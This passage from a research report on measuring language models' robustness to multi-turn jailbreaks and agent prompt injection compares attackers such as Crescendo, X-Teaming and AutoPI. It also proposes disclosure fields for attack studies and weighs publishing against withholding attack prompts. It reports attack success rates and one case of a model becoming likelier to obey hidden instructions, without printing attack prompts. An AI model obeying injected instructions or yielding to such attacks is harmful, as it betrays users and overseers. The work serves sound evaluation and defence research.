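| Ministral 3 8B | 87.4% | 21 | 96.2% | 21 |

Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, measures this agreement. If $d_i$ is the difference between a target's two ranks and $n$ is the number of targets,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 195}{21 \times 440} \approx 0.87.$$

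The two attackers' results agree on the six most robust targets and the two most vulnerable ones, but their correlation across the 13 in between is only 0.49. A buyer could use either attacker to separate the strongest group from the weakest, but not to choose confidently between targets in the middle.

GPT-5 looks more robust than Claude Sonnet 4.5 under Crescendo and much less robust under X-Teaming. The Crescendo gap of 5.7 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about five, so Crescendo does not clearly separate the two models. The X-Teaming gap of almost 30 points is far too large to be due to chance. The two results therefore differ more in the size of the gap than in its direction.

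Of the 210 pairs of targets, 28 change order between Crescendo and X-Teaming. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro are the only one of these pairs whose gap is more than twice its standard error under both attackers. Crescendo succeeded 49.7% of the time against Grok and 62.9% against Gemini, while X-Teaming succeeded 62.3% of the time against Grok and 40.3% against Gemini. This reversal probably reflects different weaknesses in the two systems.

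*False Floors* (2026) shows why counting reversals in model order can mislead. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated models that were all equally vulnerable to each of 16 attacks. With 139 requests, random variation alone made 99.2% of model pairs change order under at least one attack. In the real data, only 43.8% of pairs did.

They then used a better test, measuring how much of the variation remains after accounting for each model's average robustness and each attack's average strength. On HarmBench data, 18.5% remained, compared with about 6.5% expected from chance. Some models are therefore unusually weak against particular attacks. On another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, 84% of the apparent effect was noise.

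The correlation of 0.87 may overstate how well a ranking would survive a larger change of attacker, because both attackers used Qwen-2.5-32B and neither was tuned to a target. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a benchmark for the models inside AI agents, reports that its original ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking from variants and 0.57 with the ranking from re-adapted attacks. About one in ten random rankings would reach a correlation of 0.57 or higher, so that result is weak evidence that the order is stable.

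In a study of newer models, by contrast, the order holds but the gaps change. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) extends the red-team study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, including its panel of five judges, to Fable 5.1. All three models faced two single-turn attacks, TAP and PAP. PAP rewrites a request once to make it more persuasive. The table gives each attack's success rate across all 7,826 requests, then its success rate among the requests that drew any reply.

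| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| TAP, answered requests only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, answered requests only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model under both attacks, and Fable 5.1 is the least robust. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are practically tied under TAP, but PAP succeeds two and a half times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 4.8. Over both attacks, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if two of the five judges are enough to confirm a success, but better if three or more must agree.

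Franco points out that much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP comes from not answering. It answered only 56% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. This helps explain how the models differ, but an attack still fails if the harmful request gets no answer. The first two rows matter more for someone choosing a safe model.

The models' ranking also depends on the type of request. TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8 and 1.1% against Fable 5.1, but on ethical and social harms the rates were 8.0% and 13.9%. Franco tested Fable 5.1 later and with a different attacker model, so part of its higher rate may come from the attacker.

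### Whether developers overfit to a known attacker

A developer can train a model to resist a known attacker without making it safer in general. Better evidence of this would be a model that improved against the known attack but stayed as vulnerable to others. A low attack success rate on a fixed test and a high one under adaptive attack do not prove it, because a stronger attacker would also succeed more often against a model whose developer had never seen the fixed test.

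Damianakis and Psounis cite two cases of this kind. In one, researchers added automatically generated prompt injections to a model's safety training, but most of these followed two templates. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. In the other, Anthropic trained early versions of Opus 5.5 to recognise instructions hidden in tool results. They became more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user pasted in.

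In Franco's tests, fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, succeeded in no more than 0.17% of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco concludes that safety training has largely stopped these well-known attacks. That is plausible, but TAP succeeded more often partly because it could revise its prompts, so comparing it with fixed disguises does not isolate the effect of training.

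Developers may not fix a weakness even after an attack that exploits it is published. PAP was a published method, yet it succeeded far more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was safer on requests about harm to children, where TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The attacker model also changed, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

Models can also score differently on a fixed test by chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how well they worked on each of 12 models. After correction for measurement noise, the correlation between rankings was 0.74 for models trained with the same recipe and 0.71 for models trained with different ones. A small set of templates could therefore make one model look safer even if its developer had never trained it against those templates.

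A live reference attacker is harder to train against than a list of templates because it writes new messages each time. But its messages still share a style, so a developer could run it thousands of times and train a filter on the conversations. Keeping the test requests secret would not hide that style.

Researchers can check for this by testing two versions of a model against both the reference attacker and a newly designed one. Suppose both attackers succeed on 40% of requests against the old version. If the reference attacker's success rate falls to 10% against the new version but the other attacker's falls only to 35%, the developer has mostly removed a weakness to the reference attacker. If both rates fall to about 10%, the improvement is probably broader.

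### One attacker program for different agents

Damianakis and Psounis's attacker, AutoPI, revises its attacks after each failure, but the program and its attacker model stay the same for every target. It is what this report calls a live attacker, and it could serve as a reference.

AutoPI uses Qwen3.6-35B to write attacks and explain why earlier ones failed. It was tested against Qwen3.6-35B itself and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools for tasks such as banking and travel. The attacker can place text in something the agent reads, and a program checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's instruction.

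| Attacker | Maximum attempts on Qwen3.6-35B | Success on Qwen3.6-35B | Success on Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's fixed text | 1 | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, revising that text | 601 | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, trying many techniques | 529 | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 5.2% |

On Qwen3.6-35B, revising the fixed text raised the success rate by almost 58 points. Sending the same text 601 times would probably have added little, because the model always output its most probable next token. The extra successes must therefore have come mostly from new wording, although the test does not show how much the feedback helped.

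On Haiku 5.5, the fixed text succeeded in four of 97 scenarios and AutoPI in six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between static and live results ranged from about two percentage points to almost 58. Researchers could not have estimated the live result for either target by adding a standard correction to the static one.

Qwen looked about two and a half times as vulnerable as Haiku under the static test and 11 times as vulnerable under AutoPI. The larger ratio needs caution because the Qwen tests covered nearly all of 949 scenarios and the Haiku tests only 97, and because Qwen also served as the attacker and in-loop judge, which may have helped AutoPI against it. A more capable attacker model might have done better against Haiku, but Damianakis and Psounis did not vary the attacker model.

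PIMiner and Climbing the Hill both learn before the test. PIMiner developed its strategies by attacking Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, so it was tuned to that target and benchmark. Climbing the Hill trained against other models and still had the highest success rate on Qwen. Neither did better than AutoPI on Haiku. These results support using a strong live attacker as a reference, though two targets are too few to show that tuning rarely matters.

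Even a strong live attacker can overlook a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which includes tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. A general adaptive attacker succeeded in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts, while one restricted to a single technique succeeded in 64%. The general attacker was free to use that technique but did not exploit it fully, so the strongest attacker a team has tried may not be the strongest available.

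### Whether adaptive effort can be measured

Two adaptive results are comparable only if the attackers put in about the same effort. Nasr and colleagues deliberately do not measure effort, because they are asking whether a defence works at all. They distinguish defences that would take an impossible amount of computation to break from those that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors. In their view, the second kind should not count as secure, whatever the exact amount of computation needed.

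Damianakis and Psounis tried to give each attacker the same amount of computing. Under that budget, PIMiner could make only 32 attempts per scenario, because its attacker model writes about ten thousand tokens each time. AutoPI's attempts took much less computing, so it could make hundreds. If they had limited target calls instead, PIMiner might have done better than AutoPI. PIMiner succeeded in 31.9% of scenarios on the first attempt and 65.4% within 100, close to the 68.2% that AutoPI reached with up to 601.

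Dividing the GPU time spent on training among attempts is as arbitrary as dividing training calls among requests. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training Climbing the Hill takes at least 78 GPU-hours. That adds about three GPU-seconds to each of the roughly 99,000 attempts in their experiments, but it would add 28 to each if a team made only 10,000.

Money is another possible measure. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) divides the amount spent attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found, meaning methods that work across many requests on a topic. It explains why this average can mislead. If a team spends \$9,900 finding one jailbreak and then \$100 making 99 minor variants, the average cost is \$100, although an attacker starting from nothing would have needed \$9,900. The leaderboard therefore also estimates the cost of finding just one jailbreak.

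That estimate also depends on the judge. When people checked replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found the leaderboard's automated judge had missed 21 of 85 harmful ones. Missed successes make a model look more expensive to break. If the attackers find no jailbreak, the money spent is only a lower bound on the cost.

These measures don't capture the skill of the people who design the attack, and the same idea may take an expert ten minutes and a novice a month. Researchers can still record the hours spent, the number of people and their experience, the target calls used for tuning, and the training cost. They should also state what the attackers knew, since knowledge of MELON's design alone raised the success rate by 19 points.

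Such records make adaptive results easier to interpret but not fully comparable. The lack of full comparability matters less when an attack succeeds, because one confirmed success proves that the target can fail at that level of effort. When an attack fails, readers need to know how hard the team tried. An adaptive attacker is therefore well suited to disproving a claim that a defence is secure, while a reference attacker is better for ranking targets or tracking changes over time.

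### Running both

A team can run the reference attacker first because it takes less work. If it often gets past a defence, the team knows the defence is weak. Zhang and colleagues ran CrescendoX against three defences without tuning it to any of them. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 80% to 86% of requests, compared with 84% without a defence. On Llama-3-70B, it succeeded on 79% to 84%, compared with 89% without a defence. These defences do not stop CrescendoX, and tailored attacks would add little to that conclusion.

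If the reference attacker rarely succeeds, the team needs an adaptive test before claiming the target is robust. The simplest approach is to tune the reference attacker on separate development requests, then run it on the test requests with the same number of target calls. Also running the tuned attacker against the undefended target shows whether the attacker has improved in general or has found a weakness in the defence. The figures below are invented.

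| Attacker, 20 target calls | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 10% |
| Tuned against the filter | 65% | 45% |

Tuning raised the success rate by five points without the filter and 35 points with it, so most of the gain came from adapting to the filter. The filter still reduced the tuned attacker's success rate by 20 points, compared with 50 points for the reference attacker. A paper should publish the two attackers' success rates separately. An average of 10% and 45% would describe neither attacker, and publishing only the higher rate would make the result depend on how hard the team worked on tuning.

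The reference attacker needs a new version number after any change that could alter a message, an in-loop verdict or the stopping point. Franco's study illustrates the problem with changing attackers without overlapping runs. The attacker in the first round was a modified Qwen3-32B. For Fable 5.1, Franco replaced it with a modified Qwen3.8-27B because the older model was no longer the strongest available. In TAP, the in-loop judge changed too.

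Franco gives three reasons to think the new attacker does not explain the whole difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The most convincing is that the newer target is safer on some requests, since a stronger attacker should not make a target look safer. The difference also varies greatly between TAP and PAP, but this is weaker evidence because PAP depends entirely on one message and may benefit more from an attacker that writes better. The third reason is that the two attacker models are similar in size, which does not guarantee similar capability.

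Franco acknowledges that running the new attacker on Fable 5 would settle the matter. For PAP, even a random sample of 500 requests would help. In such a sample, the old attacker's success rate of 0.42% corresponds to about two successes, and the 7.63% measured on Fable 5.1 to about 38. If the new attacker had about two successes against Fable 5, the attacker change could explain little of the difference, but if it had close to 38, the change could explain nearly all of it.

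A team that replaces a reference attacker therefore needs to run the old and new versions on the same set of several targets at about the same time. The targets should range from vulnerable to robust, and some should have open weights so that others can repeat the comparison. With five targets, 159 requests and a limit of 20 calls per request, each version would need at most 15,900 calls.

The overlapping runs show how the change affects different targets, but they do not give a single correction for all older results. If CrescendoX were a new version of Crescendo, adding its average gain of 16 points to the old results would predict a rate of about 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost twice the measured rate. To rank an older target against a newer one, a study has to run the same version of the attacker on both.

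## What a paper must disclose and what it may withhold

A later team can run the same version of an attacker only if the first team recorded the details of that version. Most of these details are harmless to publish, but the attacker's instructions and successful conversations could help someone jailbreak a model. Researchers disagree about whether to publish those parts.

### The list in EvalSafetyGap

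Ulurmak and Kurban name six things that a safety test has to specify before anyone can interpret its success rate:

- the kinds of request that count as harmful
- the attacker's access, which can range from fixed prompts to the conversation history or the model's weights
- the number of attempts and the stopping rule
- the judge, and how it scores refusals and partial answers
- the cost of a defence to ordinary users, including harmless requests refused
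- the target's version, system prompt, sampling settings and permitted tools

A paper on multi-turn tests should state the maximum number of turns and whether the conversation resets between trials. It should also state whether the attacker can see hidden signals from the target's safety system, and whether an attack succeeds with one harmful reply or only when the target completes a harmful task. Researchers should choose several attempt budgets before the test and report the result at each.

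A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, so Ulurmak and Kurban also ask for the access date, the model identifier and whatever the researchers can observe of the safeguards. If some of this is unavailable, they recommend a narrower claim. For example, a paper might say that an attack succeeded against a company's service in March, without attributing the result to the model alone.

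This list covers safety tests in general and describes the attacker mainly by its access. Elsewhere, Ulurmak and Kurban tell practitioners to state the "attack generator", but they do not divide it into a model, instructions and code. They also do not separate retries from restarts or the in-loop judge from the outcome judge, or ask practitioners to report exclusions or the number of target calls used. Two teams could report all six items and still run Crescendo with different attacker models and retry rules.

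### A disclosure list for multi-turn attackers

The list below fills those gaps. A field is essential if changing its value can noticeably change the success rate or its meaning. Useful fields help readers explain or recalculate a result, and optional ones mainly help another team plan a replication.

| Field | What a reader cannot do without it | Rank | In EvalSafetyGap's list |
|---|---|---|---|
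| Target version and test dates | Tell which model the rate describes | Essential | Yes |
| Target's safeguards, system prompt and sampling settings | Tell whether the model or a filter stopped an attack | Essential | Yes |
| Exact behaviour set | Test another target on the same requests | Essential | Categories only |
| Attacker model and its sampling settings | Tell a robust target from a weak attacker | Essential | No |
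| Attacker's instructions, strategies and code version | Know whether two teams ran the same attacker | Essential, but an identifier can replace the text | No |
| Feedback that the attacker sees | Tell whether it had information that a user would lack | Essential | In part |
| Limits on turns, retries, restarts and target calls | Work out how many chances the attacker had | Essential | Turns and attempts only |
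| Resets and the attacker's memory | Tell whether one try could learn from another | Essential | In part |
| Stopping rules and the replies that may count | Know why each attack ended and what the judge scored | Essential | In part |
| In-loop judge | Reproduce the conversations | Essential | No |
| Outcome judge, passing score and error rates | Compare the rate with another or correct it | Essential | In part |
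| Number of runs | Tell a difference between targets from chance | Essential | Confidence intervals only |
| Exclusions | Recalculate the rate with the missing cases included | Essential | No |
| Target calls used | Compare efficiency or plot success against calls | Useful | No |
| Effort spent on tuning | Interpret an adaptive attacker's failure | Useful, essential for adaptive attackers | In part |
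| Harmless requests refused | Tell a safe target from one that refuses everything | Useful, essential for defences | Yes |
| Stored replies and verdicts | Score the attack with another judge | Useful | No |
| Testers' access and conflicts of interest | Judge how independent the test was | Useful | Yes |
| Attacker calls, tokens and running time | Estimate the cost of a repeat | Optional | No |

A paper must disclose its test dates because providers patch known attacks. After Chao and colleagues released their prompts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. They date the test to 5 June 2024. If a paper named only the model and not the test date, its result could seem to contradict an earlier one even when both were correct.

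The way researchers run a model can affect attack success even if its weights stay the same. Chao and colleagues found differences of up to 1–3% in attack success between running some open-weight models on their own machines and running them on Together AI's service. Their leaderboard therefore records the type of service as well as the date. An effect this small could reverse the order of two closely matched targets, though it would not explain a 30-point gap.

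A paper that reports a count of target calls must disclose which calls it includes. Chao and colleagues report that one attack, Prompt with RS, needed an average of only two calls to Vicuna. That average excludes the calls its designers used to optimise the prompt template and find a good starting point. An attack that begins without that template and starting point could need many more calls before it first succeeds.

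A paper must disclose how many attacks or prompts it excluded and why. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues disclose that they dropped one of the 12 attacks because the evaluator could not score it properly. They also replaced invalid attack prompts with prompts from another attack in the same category, but do not say how many. If many of one attack's prompts were replaced, its published result partly measures a different attack.

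### A completed form

The form below describes one result from *MT-JailBench*, Crescendo's attack on GPT-5 under the smaller budget.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | GPT-5; exact release and test dates not stated |
| Safeguards | No added defence; the provider's own filters may have been active |
| Target's system prompt and sampling settings | Not stated |
| Behaviour set | The standard subset of 159 HarmBench requests |
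| Attacker model | Qwen-2.5-32B; sampling settings not stated for this experiment |
| Instructions and strategy | One fixed template with worked examples |
| Code | Public; version used not stated |
| Feedback | Conversation history and the target's text; the controller also uses the judge's score |
| Turns | At most 5 |
| Retries | At most 3 per turn, in addition to the first try |
| Restarts | None |
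| Target calls | At most 10 |
| Stopping rule | Success, the end of the last turn or the end of the budget |
| In-loop judge | GPT-4o on a five-point scale; instructions printed, passing score and exact release not stated |
| Outcome judge | The same judge, with a separate check by three judges |
| Number of runs | Not stated |
| Exclusions | Not stated |
| Target calls used | Not stated |
| Success rate | 24.8%, or 18.3% if all three judges must agree |

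Zhang and colleagues describe the budget in detail, since it was the subject of their experiment. They also print the full instructions for all three judges. Some of the missing settings may be in their public code, but they give no version number, so a reader cannot be sure that the current code produced these results.

The passing score matters because the judge's top two grades both describe harmful replies. A 4 means the reply contains explicitly prohibited content but does not directly fulfil the request, and a 5 means it complies completely. A team that counts a 4 as a success will report a higher attack success rate than one that requires a 5, and will end some conversations earlier.

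Zhang and colleagues give a temperature of 1.2 for Crescendo's messages in a later experiment on strategies. A reader cannot assume they used it here too, since that experiment was meant to make repeated runs differ.

The published rate of 24.8% doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 159 requests, since 39 would give 24.5% and 40 would give 25.2%. It does match 39 successes out of 157, so two requests probably dropped out, perhaps because of a technical error. Their effect on this rate is small.

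Missing cases can matter more elsewhere. In the same paper's test of 21 models, seven of the 63 published rates do not fit a total of 159. X-Teaming's rate of 74.17% against Llama-3-70B is one of them, and the largest total below 159 that fits is 151. If eight requests are missing, the rate on the full set could lie anywhere between these two values:

$$\frac{112}{159} \approx 70.4\%, \qquad \frac{112+8}{159} \approx 75.5\%.$$

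The lower value counts all eight as failed attacks, and the upper value counts them as successes. If the paper included a single line on exclusions, readers could tell which value is closer.

The number of calls used is also uncertain. If 39 of 157 attacks succeeded, each of the other 118 needed at least five calls to reach the end of the conversation, so GPT-5 could have generated between 629 and 1,570 replies. A team deciding whether to allow more calls would want to know whether the average was four per request, which would mean that the target rarely triggered a retry, or ten, which would mean that the attacker regularly ran out of budget.

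Filling in every blank on this form would take a few lines, and none of the answers would reveal how to write an attack.

### JailbreakBench's case for publishing prompts

JailbreakBench requires teams that submit a new attack to make its prompts public and to report the attacker's level of access and the attack's settings. The public record for each request also includes the target's reply, the judge's verdict, the number of queries and the tokens used. One example record lists 30 total queries for PAIR, with the first success on the fifth.

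Chao and colleagues introduced the rule because many researchers had withheld their prompts or code, which made their results hard to reproduce. Some public collections of jailbreaks had also gone offline. They argue that publishing adds little danger, since the code for most attacks is already open and most of the information the prompts are meant to elicit is available through search engines. They also expect developers to use the prompts to train safer models. Before the release, they shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies.

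The argument about search engines was reasonable for the benchmark's 100 behaviours and the models of 2024. It weakens as models improve, because a capable model can adapt scattered information to a person's circumstances and correct their mistakes. The argument about existing code is also weaker for a new, more effective attack than for a familiar one.

Training on attack prompts helps defenders but makes those prompts a poorer test. The most popular template from one jailbreak website worked on Vicuna but failed on every request against Llama 2 and the GPT models. Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI patched its models against it because it was well known.

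JailbreakBench bars attacks and defences from using its judge, Llama-3-70B, because a team could tune its method to exploit the judge's mistakes. The organisers may also check entries by hand and flag those with many false successes. But the judge and its instructions are public, so the rule depends largely on participants' honesty.

### MLCommons's case for withholding them

Maple and colleagues publish the general method, the types of attack, the scoring rules and an overall grade for each system. They withhold the names of the attacks, the finished prompts, the code and the detailed settings. They also keep the evaluator's component models and instructions private, so that developers cannot train a system to score well without making it safer. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine all the withheld material under controlled conditions.

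One reason to withhold details is the risk of misuse. All eight systems in the benchmark have open weights, so nobody can patch every copy after an attack becomes public. Maple and colleagues treated each publication decision as irreversible and based it on the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. They considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. They scrutinised requests about weapons of mass harm especially closely because a lack of specialised knowledge is often the main obstacle.

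Their other reason is overfitting, which would make the benchmark less useful even if publishing the prompts caused no direct harm.

Maple and colleagues also withhold each system's results for individual types of harm and attack, partly because the measurements are not precise enough. Each type of harm has only 24 original requests, and in the labelled sample the evaluator missed 16.4% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Maple and colleagues plan to publish more detailed results once they can add margins of error. However, child-safety experts advised them that results by system would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation.

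Outsiders cannot use the published error rates to correct the results. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies throughout the benchmark, even perfectly safe systems would get an unsafe rate of about 38%. The published rate under attack is only 18.65%, so the labelled replies must have been unusually hard to judge or differed from the benchmark's replies in some other way. Only someone with access to both sets could find out how they differed.

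Secrecy also leaves outsiders dependent on MLCommons to report its own errors. MLCommons itself disclosed the overlap between one attack's prompt generator and one of the tested systems. Readers who do not know which attacks the benchmark used cannot check for other such overlaps.

Some of the withheld information poses no obvious risk. Maple and colleagues say they recorded the targets' sampling settings, software versions and test dates, but do not report the values. Knowing a target's temperature would help others interpret the results without helping anyone write a jailbreak or train a model against a hidden prompt.

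### Which comparisons each policy permits

| What another team wants to do | JailbreakBench | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same prompts to a new target | Yes | Only with authorised access |
| Score the stored replies with another judge | Yes | Only with authorised access |
| Compare the overall robustness of the tested systems | Yes | Yes, within one release |
| Compare systems on one type of harm | Yes, but with few requests | Only with authorised access |
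| Test a new attack against the existing ones | Yes | Only with authorised access |
| Check whether a tested system helped write the attacks | Yes, if the submission names the models used | Only with authorised access |

MLCommons's policy suits a buyer who wants an overall comparison of the eight systems and trusts the organisation that ran it. A researcher who wants to develop or check an attack needs a policy closer to JailbreakBench's.

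Neither policy makes results from different versions comparable. MLCommons reported an average fall in safety of 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller fall as progress, because the systems, requests, attacks and evaluator all changed. Publishing every prompt would make the differences easier to see, but researchers would still have to run both versions on the same systems.

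Both benchmarks cover only single-turn attacks, where one prompt and one reply record the final attempt almost completely. Even a complete set of conversations from a live multi-turn attacker gives another team only a fixed script to replay. To run the attacker itself, the team needs the program, which is also more useful to a malicious user than a fixed list of prompts.

### Middle courses

Most fields on the disclosure list carry little risk. A paper can state the models, limits, stopping rules, judges, number of runs and exclusions without teaching anyone how to attack. The instructions, strategies, code and conversations are harder to disclose safely, but researchers can identify them without printing them.

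The simplest identifier is a version number with a short description of each change, such as "version 1.2 allows three retries instead of ten". Readers can then see that two studies used different attackers and roughly how they differ. However, the team may forget to change the number after a small edit.

Changing even one comma in a file changes its hash, so if two papers publish the same hash for their instructions, readers can conclude, without seeing the text, that both teams used identical instructions. A team can also publish the hash before testing, so that a reviewer can later confirm that nobody edited the instructions after seeing the results. This would fit Ulurmak and Kurban's proposal that researchers register attack protocols in advance.

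A hash shows whether two files differ but not by how much, so a corrected spelling mistake looks the same as a new strategy. A hash can also reveal a secret that is easy to guess. If a file contains only the name of a published attack, an outsider could hash every known name and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this, provided that the team shares the string only with reviewers.

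Controlled access lets other researchers examine the material itself. It works only if the rules specify who can apply, who decides, and how long the organisation will keep the files. Maple and colleagues say that checks should rely on retained evidence and independent review, not on developers' assurances. The access they report so far includes a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons's member organisations, which is less independent than an outsider's review. Ulurmak and Kurban offer their review protocol from the corresponding author "on reasonable request", but this may fail if the author changes jobs or stops answering.

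A benchmark organisation can also keep the attacker private and run it on other people's targets. MLCommons already splits the prompts for its ordinary safety benchmark into a public practice set and a private official one. A multi-turn version could offer a public attacker for development and use a private one for official scores. Outside teams would get comparable results without seeing the private attacker, but they would have to trust the organisation to run it correctly.

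Such an attacker is hard to keep secret from the companies whose models it tests. Every message has to reach the target, so the provider of a hosted model can store whole conversations and train on them. MLCommons tested only open-weight models partly so that it could control what happened to its prompts. Withholding the attacker still hides it from the public, but the provider has the strongest reason to overfit to it and can do so unless it agrees not to keep the conversations.

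The right policy therefore depends on the attacker. There are strong reasons to release the instructions and code for a reference attacker built from published methods such as Crescendo. The code for several multi-turn attacks is already public, and the *Jailbreak Foundry* results showed that attacks are hard to reproduce reliably from written descriptions. A new attacker that works much better than the public ones is a stronger candidate for controlled access, at least until developers have time to respond. In either case, the paper can publish the rest of the form.

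### What developers report and what official guidance requires

Developers describe safety tests in system cards and safety reports. Ulurmak and Kurban's audit of public evidence on ten models gives some idea of how often these tests include persistent attackers. They found published single-attempt attack success rates for seven models, but 100-attempt rates for only two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They had to estimate the 100-attempt rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.

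An omitted figure can greatly change how robust a model appears. On the audit's scale, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.95 for resisting a single attempt and 0.37 for resisting 100. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against using the scores to rank the models because they come from different test protocols.

The audit used independent tests as well as developers' own documents, and it recorded whether a figure existed but not whether its source specified the attacker model, instructions or judges. It is therefore only indirect evidence about system cards. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, gives a limit of 150 attempts for its adaptive attackers. That limit is one of the essential fields, but readers would need the others to run a comparable test.

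Developers also choose which tests to report. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that a company may emphasise the defences it has evaluated and leave out attacks it did not run. A completed form would not prevent this, but it would show how hard the company tried in the tests it reported.

International standards are moving towards more consistent documentation. In November 2025, ISO/IEC published TS 42119-2, a technical specification on applying existing software-testing standards to AI systems in general (ISO/IEC, 2025). It takes a risk-based approach to choosing tests.

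Two related projects deal more directly with attacks. ISO/IEC registered part 7, on red teaming, as a project in April 2025. Its scope includes procedures for documenting and reporting findings, but only as guidance. The proposed part 8 covers systems that take and produce text, and its scope includes requirements as well as good practice in documentation. Neither scope specifically mentions the attacker's model, budget or judges. MLCommons has contributed advice on responsible disclosure to part 8, which would be a natural place for such a list.

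Neither ISO, NIST nor the UK AI Security Institute can by itself compel a company to describe its automated attacker. ISO specifications are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding, NIST's AI guidance is voluntary, and the Institute tests models in cooperation with developers but does not regulate them. Conferences and benchmark organisers can act sooner by requiring the essential fields in submissions, as JailbreakBench does with prompts.

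## Judging whether two published results can be compared

In Zhang and colleagues' test of 21 models, Crescendo succeeded on 25.2% of requests against GPT-5. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 proprietary models for the networking company Cisco and reported a multi-turn success rate of 24.68% against GPT-5.4. Because these figures come from separate tests, their similarity doesn't establish that OpenAI's later model is no harder to jailbreak than the earlier one.

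To check that conclusion, the reader can state the claim, compare the settings of the two studies, sort the differences by whether anyone can correct them, and then decide whether the conclusion holds.

### Stating the claim and lining up the settings

The claim determines which settings have to match. "GPT-5.4 is no more robust than GPT-5" compares two targets, so everything except the target should be the same. A claim that Cisco's attack is as strong as Crescendo compares two attacks, so the target would have to match.

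The reader then writes the settings from the disclosure list in two columns, here with the main ones.

| Setting | Cisco, GPT-5.4 | MT-JailBench, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's reasoning mode | Not stated | On |
| Requests | Cisco's own curated prompts | 159 from HarmBench |
| Attacker model | Not stated | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| Strategies | Five families, pooled | Crescendo only |
| Turns | Not stated | At most 5 |
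| Retries and restarts | Not stated | At most 3 retries per turn, no restarts |
| Target calls | Not stated | At most 20 |
| Stopping rule | Not stated | Success, the last turn or the end of the budget |
| Outcome judge | Not stated | GPT-4o on a five-point scale |
| What the rate counts | Attacks, about 466 per model | Requests, with one conversation each |

A setting that a paper doesn't report counts as a difference between the two results until someone finds out what it was. Published code sometimes shows the setting, but Chouldechova and colleagues found in their literature review that it often omits the calculation of the success rate. If the code doesn't show the setting, the reader has to ask the authors.

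Cisco's earlier study of open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), is more specific. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo both to write the attacks and to score the replies, and applied five strategies to each of 96 harmful aims in conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns. The 2026 report also uses five strategy families but doesn't say whether it kept the other settings, so a reader cannot copy them into the table for that report. If Cisco kept GPT-3.5 Turbo, the low attack success rates against the strongest models could partly reflect a weak attacker.

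Readers may even have to infer the unit of counting. The 2026 report does not explain how an attack relates to a conversation. It covers 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model with 4.8 attacks in each. Most categories of harm have five attacks per model. Most likely, a "conversation" groups the attacks on one harmful aim, with one attack for each strategy.

If so, Cisco's rate per attack is a reasonable match for Crescendo, which got one conversation per request. It would be a poor match for an attacker that restarts with new strategies. If each aim gets five attacks and a share $a$ of all attacks succeeds, the share of aims with at least one success lies between

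$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \min(1,\, 5a).$$

For GPT-5.4, that is anywhere from 25% to 100%. Cisco could calculate the exact figure from its records in minutes.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. In its announcement, Cisco argues that companies need protection outside the model, such as guardrails and monitoring, and says the findings inform its product AI Defense. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and several are favorable to the models. However, Cisco's researchers chose some prompts for their high success rates without saying which models the prompts had succeeded against. That choice could make those models look weaker than the rest, and outsiders cannot check this without the prompts.

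Even a large gap between two results is unlikely to outweigh such mismatches. In MT-JailBench, changing only the scoring rule lowered one attack's success rate by 69 points, a smaller budget lowered another's by 36, and different refinement and flow control changed a third's by 37.

### Differences that stored records can repair

Anyone with the stored replies can remove differences in how researchers counted the results. Recalculation can't remove differences that affected what the attacker or target wrote, because the stored replies don't show what either would have written under other settings.

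| Difference | Repair from stored records | When the repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome judge | Score both sets of replies with the same judge | A team kept only its verdicts |
| One budget larger than the other | Count only successes within the smaller number of calls | The log does not give the order of calls, or the attacker planned around its total |
| Different request lists | Compare results on the requests that both lists contain | The lists barely overlap, or the attacker learned from earlier requests |
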